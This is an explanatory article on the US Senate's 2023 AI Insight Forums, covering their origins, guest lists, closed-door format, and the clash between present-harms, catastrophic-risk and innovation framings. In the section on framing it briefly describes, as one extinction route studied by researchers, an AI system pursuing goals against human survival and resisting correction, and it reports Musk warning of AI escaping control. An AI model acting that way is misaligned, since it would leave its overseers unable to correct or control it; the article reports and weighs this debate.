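# Senator Schumer's 2023 AI Insight Forums and the dispute over which AI risks come first

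## Why the Senate held the forums, and what the participants disagreed about

The AI Insight Forums were nine closed-door meetings on artificial intelligence that four US senators held between September 13 and December 6, 2023. Chuck Schumer of New York, then the Democratic majority leader, convened them with Martin Heinrich, a New Mexico Democrat, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds of South Dakota and Todd Young of Indiana. The four called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. More than 150 people took part, including company heads, academics, union leaders, civil-rights advocates, investors and retired military officers. The senators wanted to prepare their colleagues to write laws on AI, and in May 2024 they published a policy roadmap that drew on the forums.

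The participants disagreed mostly about what Congress should deal with first. Some pointed to damage that AI systems were already doing. Others feared that much more powerful systems could kill people on a vast scale or escape human control. A third group thought the greater danger was that the United States would regulate too much, invest too little and fall behind China.

### How AI reached Congress

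OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. By the following April it had more than 100 million monthly users, according to Competition Policy International's *Senate Majority Leader Schumer Lays Groundwork For US To Regulate AI*. Teachers raised the first concerns, which were about homework. Within months, people were also worried about falsehoods, copyright and jobs (Fortune, 2023).

On March 22, 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed, as did Elon Musk. By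 December the letter had nearly 34,000 signatures, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). The signatories warned of losing control of civilisation, but also of propaganda and the automation of jobs. They proposed remedies including watermarks for synthetic content, outside audits and liability for harm that AI causes.

The second document was much shorter, a single sentence released on May 30 by the Center for AI Safety, another non-profit. Its signatories declared that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The names listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) drew more attention than the sentence itself. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic,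 the companies building the most advanced systems, also signed, but nobody from Meta's leadership did.

Between the two documents, on May 16, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held a hearing with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened by playing a clone of his own voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. He listed harms "we've seen" already, including housing discrimination, impersonation fraud and harassment of women, then named the loss of millions of jobs as perhaps the biggest nightmare, according to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) reported that Altman proposed an agency to license the most powerful systems. Under licensing, a developer would need government permission before building or releasing such a system.

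The two open letters probably did less to cause the forums than the sequence of events suggests. Schumer announced an AI effort on April 13, three weeks after the first letter, but the Senate Democrats' announcement, *Schumer Launches Major Effort To Get Ahead Of Artificial Intelligence*, described months of earlier discussion and called China's new draft rules a "wake-up call". Schumer did speak of preventing "potentially catastrophic damage" to the country, but his proposal was mostly about transparency. Independent experts would test AI products before release, and users would see the results. Extinction became a bigger part of the conversation after May. Pecorin's (2023) ABC News story on Schumer's next move, *Schumer unveils new AI framework as Congress wades into regulatory space*, began with the extinction statement.

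### The SAFE Innovation Framework

In early June the four senators invited their colleagues to three senators-only briefings on AI. Schumer, Young and colleagues (2023) listed the topics as the current state of the technology, its frontier and how to keep American leadership there, and its use by the military and intelligence agencies. The last briefing was classified.

Then, on June 21, Schumer gave a speech at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The text, Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks To Launch SAFE Innovation Framework*, is the nearest thing the forums have to a founding document. SAFE stands for security, accountability, foundations and explainability:

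- Security covered two rather different things: keeping AI out of the hands of foreign adversaries and criminal groups, and protecting American workers from losing their livelihoods.
- Accountability was about companies that track children, exploit people with addictions, use racially biased hiring tools or take creative work without paying for it.
- Foundations meant democratic ones, above all elections, which Schumer thought fabricated images and mass-produced chatbot persuasion could discredit as early as 2024.
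- Explainability meant that an ordinary user should be able to learn why a system gave one answer and not another. Schumer did not want to force companies to reveal their algorithms, and admitted that even experts often could not say why an algorithm produced its answers.

Schumer ranked innovation above the four goals that SAFE stands for and called it the "north star". Part of the argument for safeguards was that they would support innovation, because the development of AI would slow down or stop if people did not trust the technology.

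Schumer also announced the forums in this speech and explained why committee hearings were not enough. In a hearing, witnesses read opening statements and each senator then asks questions for five minutes, often on a different subject from the last. Schumer thought AI would change too much before hearings produced a policy. Congress had little existing AI law to build on, and experts did not agree on which questions to ask. So the senators would bring people with opposing views together to argue, "doing years of work in a matter of months". The committees would keep holding hearings, and their chairs would still have to propose the bills, as Axios (2023) noted.

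This complaint has some merit. At the May hearing, Richard Durbin, who chaired the full Judiciary Committee, said the Senate was created to slow things down. Hearings also didn't guarantee a wider range of voices. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied the six AI oversight hearings that Blumenthal's subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony, and found that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. But anyone could watch those hearings, and the decision to close the forums to the public and the press started a separate dispute.

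Schumer, the Senate majority leader, included a first list of ten topics in his speech. Most were expected, such as copyright, the workforce, national security and privacy. The seventh, between national security and "AI's role in our social world", was "guarding against doomsday scenarios".

### Three frames

Scholars of political communication have long studied framing. In the best-known definition, which Willamette University's *Selection and Salience (Entman)* quotes, the communication scholar Robert Entman described it as selecting certain parts of a situation and making them prominent, so that an audience is led towards one account of the problem, its causes and its remedy.

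*Framing* (Entman, 2015), a Danish translation of the 1993 article, takes its main example from an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that shows how strong the effect can be. Participants chose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain, and the other had a one-third chance of saving all 600. With the options described this way, 72 percent took the certain one. When the experimenters described that same option as one in which 400 people would die, only 22 percent chose it. More importantly for the Senate, Entman also argues that what a frame leaves out can steer an audience as much as what it includes. A senator who hears only about killer pathogens has no particular reason to ask about mortgage algorithms, and the reverse is also true.

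Three frames competed at the forums.

Civil-rights organisations, unions and many academics who study deployed systems use the present-harms frame, in which the problem is the damage AI systems already cause, such as biased decisions about loans and jobs, surveillance, deception and lost work. They want regulators to enforce existing civil-rights law against AI, companies to test their systems before and after release, and workers to have a say in how employers use the technology.

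In the catastrophic-risk frame, the problem is that advanced AI could cause mass death, human extinction or permanent loss of human control. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, distinguish two routes to extinction. The first is accident or misuse, such as someone using AI to design a pathogen. The second is an AI system that pursues goals in conflict with human survival and resists correction. Bengio, Russell and Malo Bourgon brought this frame to the forums. Bourgon was from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the second route. The frame's usual remedies are aimed at the most powerful systems: licences, independent audits, government tracking of large computing clusters, or a halt.

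The innovation camp, which included venture capitalists such as Marc Andreessen, technology trade groups and defence contractors, saw the main danger as losing AI's benefits, or the US lead over China, through too little investment or too much regulation. It asked for public research money and faster military purchasing. Several allies in think tanks argued that existing laws covered much of what worried the other two camps.

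The first two frames are compatible in principle, since a legislature can regulate hiring software and bioweapon risks in the same year. Their supporters disagree largely because of what Swoboda and colleagues call the distraction argument. It holds that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate and draws politicians toward hypothetical future systems, all to the detriment of people whom AI is hurting now. Swoboda and colleagues find these causal claims weak. Investment soared in 2023, but they think the simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the fear. They also point out that many signatories of the extinction statement were academics and others without the executives' financial interests. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper is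 not disinterested, though its point about ChatGPT seems right regardless. A more modest version of the distraction argument is only that meeting time is limited, so the time senators spend on one danger leaves less for others.

Many participants worried about both present harms and catastrophic risks. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, mentioned misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks when announcing the extinction statement. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, published a joint letter calling for policies against both current and future harms. Okezue Bell, president of the technology-justice group Fidutam, told Miller that discrimination and disinformation could "snowball" into existential risks. On that view, addressing present harms also helps prevent catastrophe. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks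 and global governance* (2024) quotes 2023 testimony to the Judiciary Committee in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI developer Anthropic, described "a spectrum of problems" with a threat to humanity at its far end. Schumer's own framework ranked innovation first, gave most of its detail to present harms and also put doomsday scenarios on the agenda. This breadth made it easy to support but did not settle much about priorities.

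### From a forum to a law

The forums had no power to pass legislation. In the Senate, a senator introduces a bill, which then goes to the committee with jurisdiction over its subject. AI was an awkward fit for this process because, as the AI Working Group acknowledged, it does not fall neatly within any one committee's jurisdiction. One committee handles elections, another handles copyright, and a third handles military systems.

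A Senate committee's chair decides whether to schedule a mark-up, the meeting at which members amend a bill and vote on sending it to the full Senate. Most bills never get one. Amy Klobuchar chaired the committee that oversees federal elections, and her bill to ban deceptive AI-generated material about federal candidates had Republican co-sponsors. Even so, she said in November 2023 that the bill needed more sponsors before a mark-up might happen, according to Miller.

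After mark-up, the majority leader matters most because the leader controls the Senate's schedule. But opponents can block a vote by prolonging debate indefinitely, a tactic known as the filibuster, unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate. Axios' *Scoop* (2023) pointed to this threshold on the day Schumer's effort became public. Democrats and the independents allied with them held 51 seats, so an AI bill needed at least nine Republican votes, which is one reason half of the working group was Republican.

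The Republican-controlled House of Representatives would then have to pass the same text, and the president would have to sign it. Any bill not enacted by the end of the two-year Congress in January 2025 would expire and have to be reintroduced. Stars and Stripes (2023) noted that lawmakers had already struggled for years to pass rules on data privacy and competition.

Each year Congress has to pass appropriations bills, which fund the government, and by long custom it also passes the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets military policy. Leaders of both parties are reluctant to let these must-pass bills fail, so members try to attach smaller measures that would struggle to pass alone. Senate Democrats' *Schumer Dear Colleague On Upcoming Work Period* (2023) listed both kinds of bill alongside the AI framework in Schumer's plan for that summer. This route favours spending and defence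 provisions over broad new duties for private companies, which gave the innovation camp an advantage before the forums began.

### The nine forums

By autumn the senators had turned June's ten topics into nine meetings, most of them held two to a day. The eighth was the doomsday session, though its official name in the senators' roadmap was the milder "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

| Forum | Date in 2023 | Official name | Main subjects |
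|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 13 | Inaugural Forum | Whether and how government should regulate AI; elections, jobs, security, privacy |
| 2 | October 24 | Supporting U.S. Innovation in AI | Research funding, open models (which anyone can download and modify), safeguards |
| 3 | November 1 | AI and the Workforce | Job loss, productivity, workers' say over AI |
| 4 | November 1 | High Impact Uses of AI | Lending, housing, hiring, health care, facial recognition |
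| 5 | November 8 | Elections and Democracy | Deepfakes, voter suppression, watermarks |
| 6 | November 8 | Privacy and Liability | A national privacy law; who pays when AI causes harm |
| 7 | November 29 | Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, and Copyright | Training data, digital replicas of performers, news content |
| 8 | December 6 | Safeguarding Against AI Risks | Doomsday scenarios, human-level AI, biological weapons |
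| 9 | December 6 | National Security | Competition with China, military purchasing, technical staff |

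## How participants were chosen and how the sessions ran

The four hosts drew up a new guest list for each forum. In the roadmap, the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group said it wanted each forum to include companies that build or use AI, from startups to established firms; suppliers of the hardware and software behind it; and academics and civil society, including think tanks, unions and civil-rights leaders. The senators didn't explain why they chose one company or advocate over another.

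Only five people attended two forums. Four came from the defence industry or a think tank concerned with technological competition: Alex Karp of the military software company Palantir, Eric Fanning of the Aerospace Industries Association, and Eric Schmidt and Ylli Bajraktari of the Special Competitive Studies Project. The fifth was Amanda Ballantyne, who ran the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American union federation.

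### Inside the sessions

An ordinary hearing has about three witnesses, according to a slide presentation by Wagstaff (2025). Each forum had 15 to 22 people around one table. The organisers described the first and later forums as "a dialogue between experts" in a schedule that Axios obtained before the first meeting.

The hosts planned the first forum as two three-hour sessions of guided questions, with Schumer moderating in the morning and Rounds in the afternoon (Seddiq, *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event*). Each participant had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). With 22 participants, these opening statements could take 66 minutes, more than a third of the morning session.

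The other senators listened and could submit written questions, but they could not question the guests directly, according to NBC News' *Senators voice skepticism about Schumer's AI summit*. Schumer intended this. At an IBM event in July, which VentureBeat covered, he described experts talking to each other "while senators and our staffs and others just listen". In his published remarks, *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, he likewise said the legislators' job was to listen and learn before the committees took over.

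Later forums were shorter. The second lasted three hours, and the fourth, sixth and eighth lasted two, which the hosts split in half. At the sixth, Schumer (2023), in *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*, announced an hour on privacy with Young as co-leader, and Heinrich and Rounds led the second part, on liability. These meetings had more conversation than the first, but still not much time for it. At the fourth forum, two hours shared equally among the 16 guests would have given each seven and a half minutes, minus the time the senators spent speaking.

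Some guests got much less than an equal share of the speaking time. Dominique Harrison, a racial-equity researcher, told Miller that there wasn't time to raise a hand again and answer the banks' optimistic account of AI in lending. Several people in the room said that Hoan Ton-That, the head of the facial-recognition company Clearview AI, had a notable amount of airtime. Miller attributed this partly to the looser format and partly to the prominence of facial recognition in the discussion. The moderators' choices also affected who spoke. At the ninth forum, Schumer gave the first few questions to Schmidt, a former head of Google who wanted more government money for military AI. Schumer acknowledged the lack of time early on, conceding in *Majority Leader Schumer Closing Remarks At The Senate's Second AI Insight Forum* that the group had not explored every topic in the detail it wanted.

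### Counting the guests

The dispute over balance began with the first list, which named 22 people. Twelve ran, had co-founded or had once run technology companies, among them Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Bill Gates. Two led trade associations, one for film studios and one for aerospace. The other eight were three union presidents, the heads of two civil-rights organisations (Maya Wiley and Janet Murguía), and three researchers or critics of the industry (Rumman Chowdhury, Deborah Raji and Tristan Harris).

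Miller put the share from high-profile technology companies at around 60 percent. The Daily Beast's *Congress Is Blowing It When It Comes to AI Regulation* counted 13 technology chief executives, or 59 percent of the 22, although its examples include Gates and Schmidt, who were no longer chief executives. A count of 12 gives 55 percent. The industry had a majority on any of these counts, so the difference is too small to affect the argument.

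But the roadmap's appendix lists 31 people for the same day. The nine additional people all came from organisations already on the list of 22. For example, Brad Smith joined Satya Nadella from Microsoft, and Nick Clegg joined Zuckerberg from Meta. Seddiq's account of the plan explains most of the additions. All 22 would attend in the morning, and deputies would replace some of the executives after lunch. Not all the additions were stand-ins, since the Center for Humane Technology described both of its co-founders, Harris and Aza Raskin, as invited speakers. The technology-company side made up 17 of the 31, again 55 percent.

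This discrepancy explains most of the conflicting totals in accounts of the forums. The appendix has 174 entries for 169 different people. Lazzaro (2023), in *2023's most pleasant surprise*, put the number of guests at 165, which is the total if the first forum had 22 people instead of 31. Miller's running counts of 108 after six forums and 127 after seven start from 22 as well. Miller and the appendix also list different people for the Service Employees International Union at the fourth forum and for the trial lawyers' association at the sixth.

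Industry's share of the guests fell after the first forum. Of the 108 guests at the first six forums, Miller counted 44 from industry, nearly 40 from civil society and 14 from academia. The civil society guests can't all be counted on the present-harms side, because Miller's category was broad. It included unions and Black civic groups, but also the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Other think-tank guests, such as Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute, argued that existing law already covered many of the problems.

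Miller found 13 union representatives among the first 127 guests, about one in ten. The appendix supports that number, or 14 if Ballantyne is included, who represented the AFL-CIO's technology institute rather than a union in the narrow sense. The table below includes Ballantyne. Its guest data come from the appendix and its senator data from Miller, who recorded anyone present for at least part of a session.

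| Forum | Guests listed | From unions | Senators recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Inaugural | 31 (22 in the morning) | 3 | More than 65 in total |
| 2. Innovation | 21 | 1 | No full list |
| 3. Workforce | 15 | 5 | No list |
| 4. High-impact uses | 16 | 1 | No list |
| 5. Elections | 18 | 0 | 11 besides the hosts, forums 5 and 6 together |
| 6. Privacy and liability | 16 | 1 | (see forum 5) |
| 7. Transparency and copyright | 19 | 3 | 5 besides the hosts |
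| 8. AI risks | 17 | 1 | 2 besides the hosts |
| 9. National security | 21 | 1 | 5 besides the hosts |

Unions had a third of the seats when the subject was work, but hardly any when it was research funding, elections or weapons. The ninth forum was the most lopsided, with two civil-liberties organisations (the American Civil Liberties Union and the Brennan Center for Justice) and one union among 21 guests, most of whom came from technology companies, defence contractors or the national-security establishment. The second forum, on innovation, had 12 industry executives and one labour leader, according to an Axios count cited in Turkopticon's *20+ Groups Tell Congress*. That press release announced a letter in which 24 organisations asked Schumer to put workers' rights at the centre of the process.

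Some complaints about the lists concerned expertise more than numbers. Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, predicted before the first forum that many of the chief executives would just recite what their policy and communications staff had prepared. Raji suspected that officials had invited so few academics and advocates because they wrongly assumed those people knew less about the technology. The linguist Emily Bender similarly told The Daily Beast it was a myth that only the people who build AI understand it well enough to inform regulation. Clément Delangue, who runs the AI company Hugging Face and was on the list himself, publicly conceded that it might not be the most representative.

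Young, one of the hosts, thought this criticism unhelpful and asked who was missing, according to the Washington Examiner's *Schumer AI forum draws ire of Big Tech foes in the Senate* (2023). More than 70 artists who work with generative AI had written to Schumer asking for a voice, Axios reported. Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, was still asking for more human-rights groups after the second forum. The hosts widened the range of guests as the series went on. Julia Stoyanovich, a New York University computer scientist who attended the fourth forum, welcomed that but pointed out that the unbalanced first forum was probably the most visible.

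### Which senators were listening

The first forum was by far the best attended by senators, drawing more than 65, about two-thirds of the chamber. At the eighth, Miller recorded only Senators Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla besides the hosts, even though the room was more crowded than usual with guests and staff.

The famous guests are the obvious explanation for the early turnout, though probably not the only one. The first meeting was new, and senators who had spent a day at it in September had less reason to spend another. The later forums also covered narrower subjects and were usually held two to a day, alongside ordinary Senate business. Whatever the cause, most senators who attended any forum attended the one where company leaders most dominated the guest list.

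Wiley and Murguía spoke at the first forum, so the civil-rights movement also had its largest Senate audience there. The specialists lost the most, because they spoke at later forums that fewer senators attended. Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who studies AI products that don't work, came to the fourth. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the best-known scientists in the catastrophic-risk camp, spoke at the eighth. Most senators who heard about extinction at a forum therefore heard about it from Musk and Schmidt, who both raised the subject in September, and not from Bengio or Russell. On these figures, it is hard to argue that the doomsday session took much of the Senate's attention away from present harms; if any session did, it was the first.

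The party breakdown was a worse sign for the chances of passing a law. Miller's lists for the forums from November 8 onwards include 15 senators besides the hosts. Thirteen were Democrats, and one was Angus King, an independent allied with them. The only Republican was Bill Cassidy of Louisiana, who attended the national-security forum. Even with Rounds and Young in favour, a bill would have needed at least seven more Republicans to overcome a filibuster.

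These lists are probably incomplete. Mike Capps, who ran the AI company Howso and spoke at the seventh forum, told Lazzaro that many senators came in and out to listen. Miller lists five for that day. Capps also saw around 80 congressional staff members taking notes. Committee staff do most of the drafting, so an argument can reach a bill through an aide whose senator never entered the room. That influence is nearly impossible to trace, unlike a senator's attendance.

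### What the public could see afterwards

The hosts kept out the press and the public, and published no transcript. Schumer's office did release opening remarks and some closing remarks, and it posted the guests' written statements under their names, as in *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The roadmap's appendix has no links for the first forum, but it links to statements from nearly all of the 143 guests it lists for the second to ninth. The few without a link include Claude Cummings, the president of the Communications Workers of America, at the third forum; Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at Hugging Face, at the fourth; and Ballantyne at the eighth.

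The public record of that meeting depends on what participants chose to release or tell reporters. IBM released a preview of its chief executive's remarks, according to Michigan Public's *The who's who of the tech world meet with senators* (2023), and Axios saw a copy of Zuckerberg's. Jalonick and O'Brien relied on a person in the room who spoke anonymously because of the forum's rules. Wiley, Harris and Raskin discussed the meeting in the media afterwards.

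Written statements are evidence of each guest's position, but they don't show who answered whom, which arguments the senators followed up or whether anyone conceded a point. The sources for those exchanges are Miller's interviews with participants and the senators' summaries in the roadmap. Each summary is a paragraph long and rarely attributes a view to a named person.

In their summary of the ninth forum, the senators wrote that participants agreed on the need for "robust investments" in AI to keep an edge over adversaries. But Matthew Biggs, the union president at the forum, told Miller that he had objected when technology companies asked the government to "make big bets on AI" and had warned against throwing billions of dollars at something uncertain. Patrick Toomey of the American Civil Liberties Union wanted enforceable safeguards on national-security uses. The senators' summary includes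 neither point. It isn't necessarily false, since Biggs may well have supported investment with strict oversight, but someone who read only the summary would not know that anyone had objected. A transcript would have shown what each of them said.

### The dispute over closed doors

In June 2023, before the forums began, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, which assesses countries' AI policies, wrote to Schumer to object to the secrecy of the senators-only briefings that preceded them. "The work of the Congress should be conducted in the open," the group argued in the letter, which VentureBeat quoted. It wanted public hearings and a public record of any risks that senators had identified. The last briefing was classified, so it could not have been held in public, but the forums were not classified.

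Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat and a member of Schumer's leadership team, became the most prominent critic in September. Warren feared that wealthy executives would shape the rules to protect their dominance, and objected to the closed doors and the ban on questions. Warren told the Washington Examiner that senators already had a place to question companies: "It's called a hearing." Witnesses at hearings sometimes testify under oath, and Raw Story reported a related criticism that executives who had not been sworn in did not risk perjury. Warren attended the first forum and complained afterwards that senators had no chance to test their views against each other's.

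Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He thought the union leaders and civil-rights advocates were there to make the list look better. John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, said committees were already holding hearings and drafting bills. He found it inefficient to have senators sit through a day of discussion without being able to ask questions.

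Outside Congress, the advocacy group Fight for the Future wanted more organisations representing Black, brown, disabled and queer people. Its strongest attack came on November 1, when it condemned the invitation to Clearview AI, a company that had faced bans and lawsuits in several countries (Fight for the Future, 2023). The group also claimed that Schumer had initially excluded civil-rights groups, but this was overstated, since Wiley and Murguía attended the first forum. At the fourth forum, a labour leader challenged Clearview's Ton-That over the use of facial recognition to monitor workers and identify protesters, which could not have happened if the company had stayed away.

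The hosts defended keeping the meetings private as necessary for honest discussion. In the roadmap they wrote that they wanted experts to challenge each other in a "candid and productive manner". Rounds told NBC News that closing the doors would prevent grandstanding for the cameras and let senators feel comfortable asking about a subject they might not know well. Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, made a similar point to Communications Daily (2023). Richard Durbin told the same outlet that he generally preferred open meetings, but thought the informality useful and hoped more open ones would follow.

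Rounds's second reason doesn't fit the first forum, where most senators were not allowed to ask questions aloud. The German Marshall Fund's *Taking Stock of the First AI Insight Forum* points out that prepared remarks from chief executives are of limited use if the aim is to let lawmakers ask questions without fear of looking uninformed. The candour argument is also weak for that day, since at least two companies' remarks reached journalists in writing. The Senate didn't need a closed room to hear from these companies. Altman had testified in public in May, and Brad Smith of Microsoft did so the day before the forum.

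The case for holding the meetings in private is stronger for the later ones. Capps thought closed doors had kept the discussion focused, because nobody was trying to produce a partisan moment for television, and found the senators' questions strong and well informed. Capps is one participant from one forum and ran a company with an interest in the outcome, but other guests, including some who disagreed with the industry, also described the later discussions to Miller as thoughtful and civil.

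Warren's argument also has a weakness, because executives already lobby senators in private all the time. Richard Blumenthal, who defended the forums, said he had met Smith before the public hearing and saw nothing wrong with learning from any source willing to help. Warren had predicted that nobody would push back against the companies, but on that point the forums were an improvement on ordinary private meetings, where no union president or civil-rights lawyer is present.

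Before the series began, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who later attended the second forum, told VentureBeat that people speak more directly in closed sessions because they don't have to keep to public talking points, but that nobody can hold them to what they said. The hosts could have made participants more accountable by publishing a fuller summary with names attached, or by opening some of the nine sessions. After the first forum, Schumer told reporters that future ones could be open to the public, according to Axios, but they all stayed closed. Tech Policy Press reported that some participants were among those who criticised the secrecy when the roadmap came out in May 2024.

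## The first forum: company chiefs and their critics in one room

Accounts of the sharpest exchanges on September 13 come mostly from people who spoke to reporters anonymously, though several participants published statements or gave interviews under their own names.

The two moderators opened with different views on regulation. In prepared remarks, Schumer told the guests that government "must play a role" in requiring safeguards, because some companies would behave badly even if most did not. Elkind (2023), in *Here's what GOP Sen. Mike Rounds told Musk, Zuckerberg, other experts*, reported that Rounds told the room that whether and how government should regulate AI was still a matter of debate.

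### Musk's warning and Raji's reply

*Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023) cites unnamed attendees as saying that Musk and Schmidt both raised existential risk, but it gives no details of Schmidt's argument. An unnamed person in the room told the journalist Cecilia Kang that Musk had warned of someone wiping out civilisation, in which case "all bets are off". Musk also described warning Chinese officials that the Communist Party would lose control of China to an exceptionally smart AI. This second remark is more interesting for policy because other participants brought up China's progress as a worry, whereas Musk was suggesting that Beijing had its own reasons to fear the technology.

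Musk was milder in public, telling reporters that the industry needed a "referee" and that a potential danger to the public called for some oversight.

According to Kang's anonymous source, Deborah Raji answered him by questioning the safety of self-driving cars, specifically Tesla's Autopilot, and Musk did not respond. Autopilot, the driver-assistance system made by Musk's company, was under scrutiny after the deaths of some drivers. The Star's *Tech leaders discuss AI policy in closed-door senate meeting*, a Bloomberg report that also relies on an unnamed attendee, gives a slightly different version, in which Raji objected because Musk seemed to be playing down concerns about self-driving cars. It is therefore unclear whether Raji or Musk turned the discussion from civilisation to self-driving cars.

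Raji's reply to Musk is better understood as an argument about priorities than as a refutation, because Autopilot's safety record doesn't show whether a far more capable system would threaten humanity. Regulators could investigate Autopilot straight away, without first settling what future machines might do.

Raji told The Washington Post, in a report the Press Herald reprinted, that she had tried to counter the idea that the danger lies in AI working too well for its makers to control. She wanted senators to think about systems that fail in ordinary use, particularly when the errors affect people whom the data underrepresent or misrepresent.

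Raji's example was GPT-4's good score on the MCAT, the admission exam for American medical schools. She told the forum that the score didn't make the model suitable for medical use, and that someone would have to evaluate it in a healthcare setting. The MCAT helps schools choose students because people who do well on it usually have other abilities that it doesn't test, such as noticing that a patient has misunderstood a question. A language model with a good score may not have those abilities. Raji also pointed to Watson, an IBM system that had failed in healthcare, with IBM's chief executive among the guests.

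This argument also applies to models much better than GPT-4, which would still need testing in the place where people meant to use them. It is compatible with worrying about catastrophe. Anyone who wants to test models for dangerous capabilities before release faces the same difficulty, because a reassuring laboratory score may not predict what happens outside the laboratory.

### Workers and minorities

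Murguía (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Murguía*, made a detailed case for acting on present harms. She led UnidosUS, the country's largest Latino civil-rights organisation, and several of her examples were decisions that people may not know a machine made. Companies often do not tell applicants for loans or jobs that an AI system screened them out. Lenders have a legal duty to look for "less discriminatory alternatives", meaning ways of assessing borrowers that do less harm to protected groups, but Murguía wrote that they too often fail to do so. She also described immigration sweeps that rely on data about people who simply "need water in their homes", apparently a reference to utility records.

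Murguía described two ways data can produce unfair results. A model can learn past discrimination from records of past decisions. Datasets can also contain too little about some groups. As many as 35 percent of Latino households had no consistent internet access at home, so data gathered online underrepresents them, and developers can't fix that by cleaning up the data they already have.

She argued that a system should not pass merely because its results are no more unfair than current practice. A lender might reply that blocking a model somewhat less biased than its loan officers would leave applicants worse off. That is a reasonable objection to an outright ban, but it is weaker against the duty to look for alternatives, since a lender can use the better model and keep searching.

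Murguía's main request was that the law require developers to involve the communities most likely to be affected, starting with the decision about whether to build a tool at all. Federal guidelines already called for consultation, but she wrote that it was "just not happening".

On jobs, Murguía noted that Latinos would make up 78 percent of new American workers between 2020 and 2030, while 57 percent of working-age Latinos had few or no digital skills. Liz Shuler, the president of the AFL-CIO, said in a speech excerpt she shared with The Washington Post that working people feared AI would "make our jobs worse, make us earn less", or cost them their jobs. She accused studio heads of threatening the livelihoods of writers and actors while Charles Rivkin, who represented the studios as head of the Motion Picture Association, was in the room.

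Shuler's second argument, according to the Communications Workers of America (CWA), was that the working conditions of raters, who test and evaluate Google's search and AI products, affect how reliable AI-generated search results are. She described the experience of Ed Stackhouse, a CWA member who worked as a rater. This was probably a shrewder argument for that audience than an appeal to fairness, because it gave senators and Google a reason to care about raters even if they had no interest in labour policy.

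Eleven weeks later, in *AFL-CIO President Shuler's Remarks Drafted for Delivery*, Shuler (2023) recalled urging the executives to involve workers while companies were still researching and developing a technology. This is her own account, from a speech promoting unions, but it fits the excerpt, and her request resembles the one Murguía made on behalf of minorities.

In a statement after the meeting, Randi Weingarten of the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) compared AI to air travel, where safety rules had helped the industry grow. This was close to Schumer's argument for safeguards. She wrote that teachers were not Luddites and that 71 percent of educators used education technology in class every day. But she thought Congress had failed to act once social media's damage to children's mental health became clear, and she did not want it to repeat the mistake.

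Maya Wiley, who led the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, told Bloomberg that the tension lay in adding safety, transparency and accountability to a fast-moving technology early enough to prevent harm. She also gave an interview two days after the forum. According to Haddad's (2023) summary in *Maya Wiley, President and CEO of the Leadership Conference*, senators told the chief executives that they had trouble trusting private industry. Some senators therefore seem to have spoken at some point, even though the rules barred them from questioning guests in the morning.

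### The promised benefits

Schumer told reporters outside that Bill Gates had talked about using AI to feed the hungry and another guest about curing cancer, according to the transcript *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. In Kang's account, Sundar Pichai of Google highlighted health and energy. One person, whom Schumer did not name, asked for $32 billion in public money for innovation, and the roadmap later included that amount as an annual spending target.

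Raji had the impression that extreme risks came up less than expected and that senators mostly repeated the promised benefits. The other accounts broadly support the first point. Jalonick and O'Brien name only Musk and Schmidt as raising existential risk. Outside the room, Schumer mentioned "doomsday scenarios" twice, both times at the end of a list that began with bias and jobs. In FedScoop's *Sen. Schumer’s first AI insight forum focuses on 2024 election, federal regulators*, he listed the day's subjects as open models, health care, elections, displaced workers, the choice of regulator, immigration and transparency, and left out doomsday scenarios. He considered deceptive election material the most urgent item, with a presidential vote due the following year.

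The second part of Raji's impression is harder to check because most senators said little or nothing during the morning. It only partly fits Schumer, who repeated the hopes about hunger and cancer but also said the country needed government guardrails, "maybe even more" than help for innovation. Other senators told reporters they had learned a lot but didn't say what. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, had expected a "nothingburger" and was glad she went, according to Miller.

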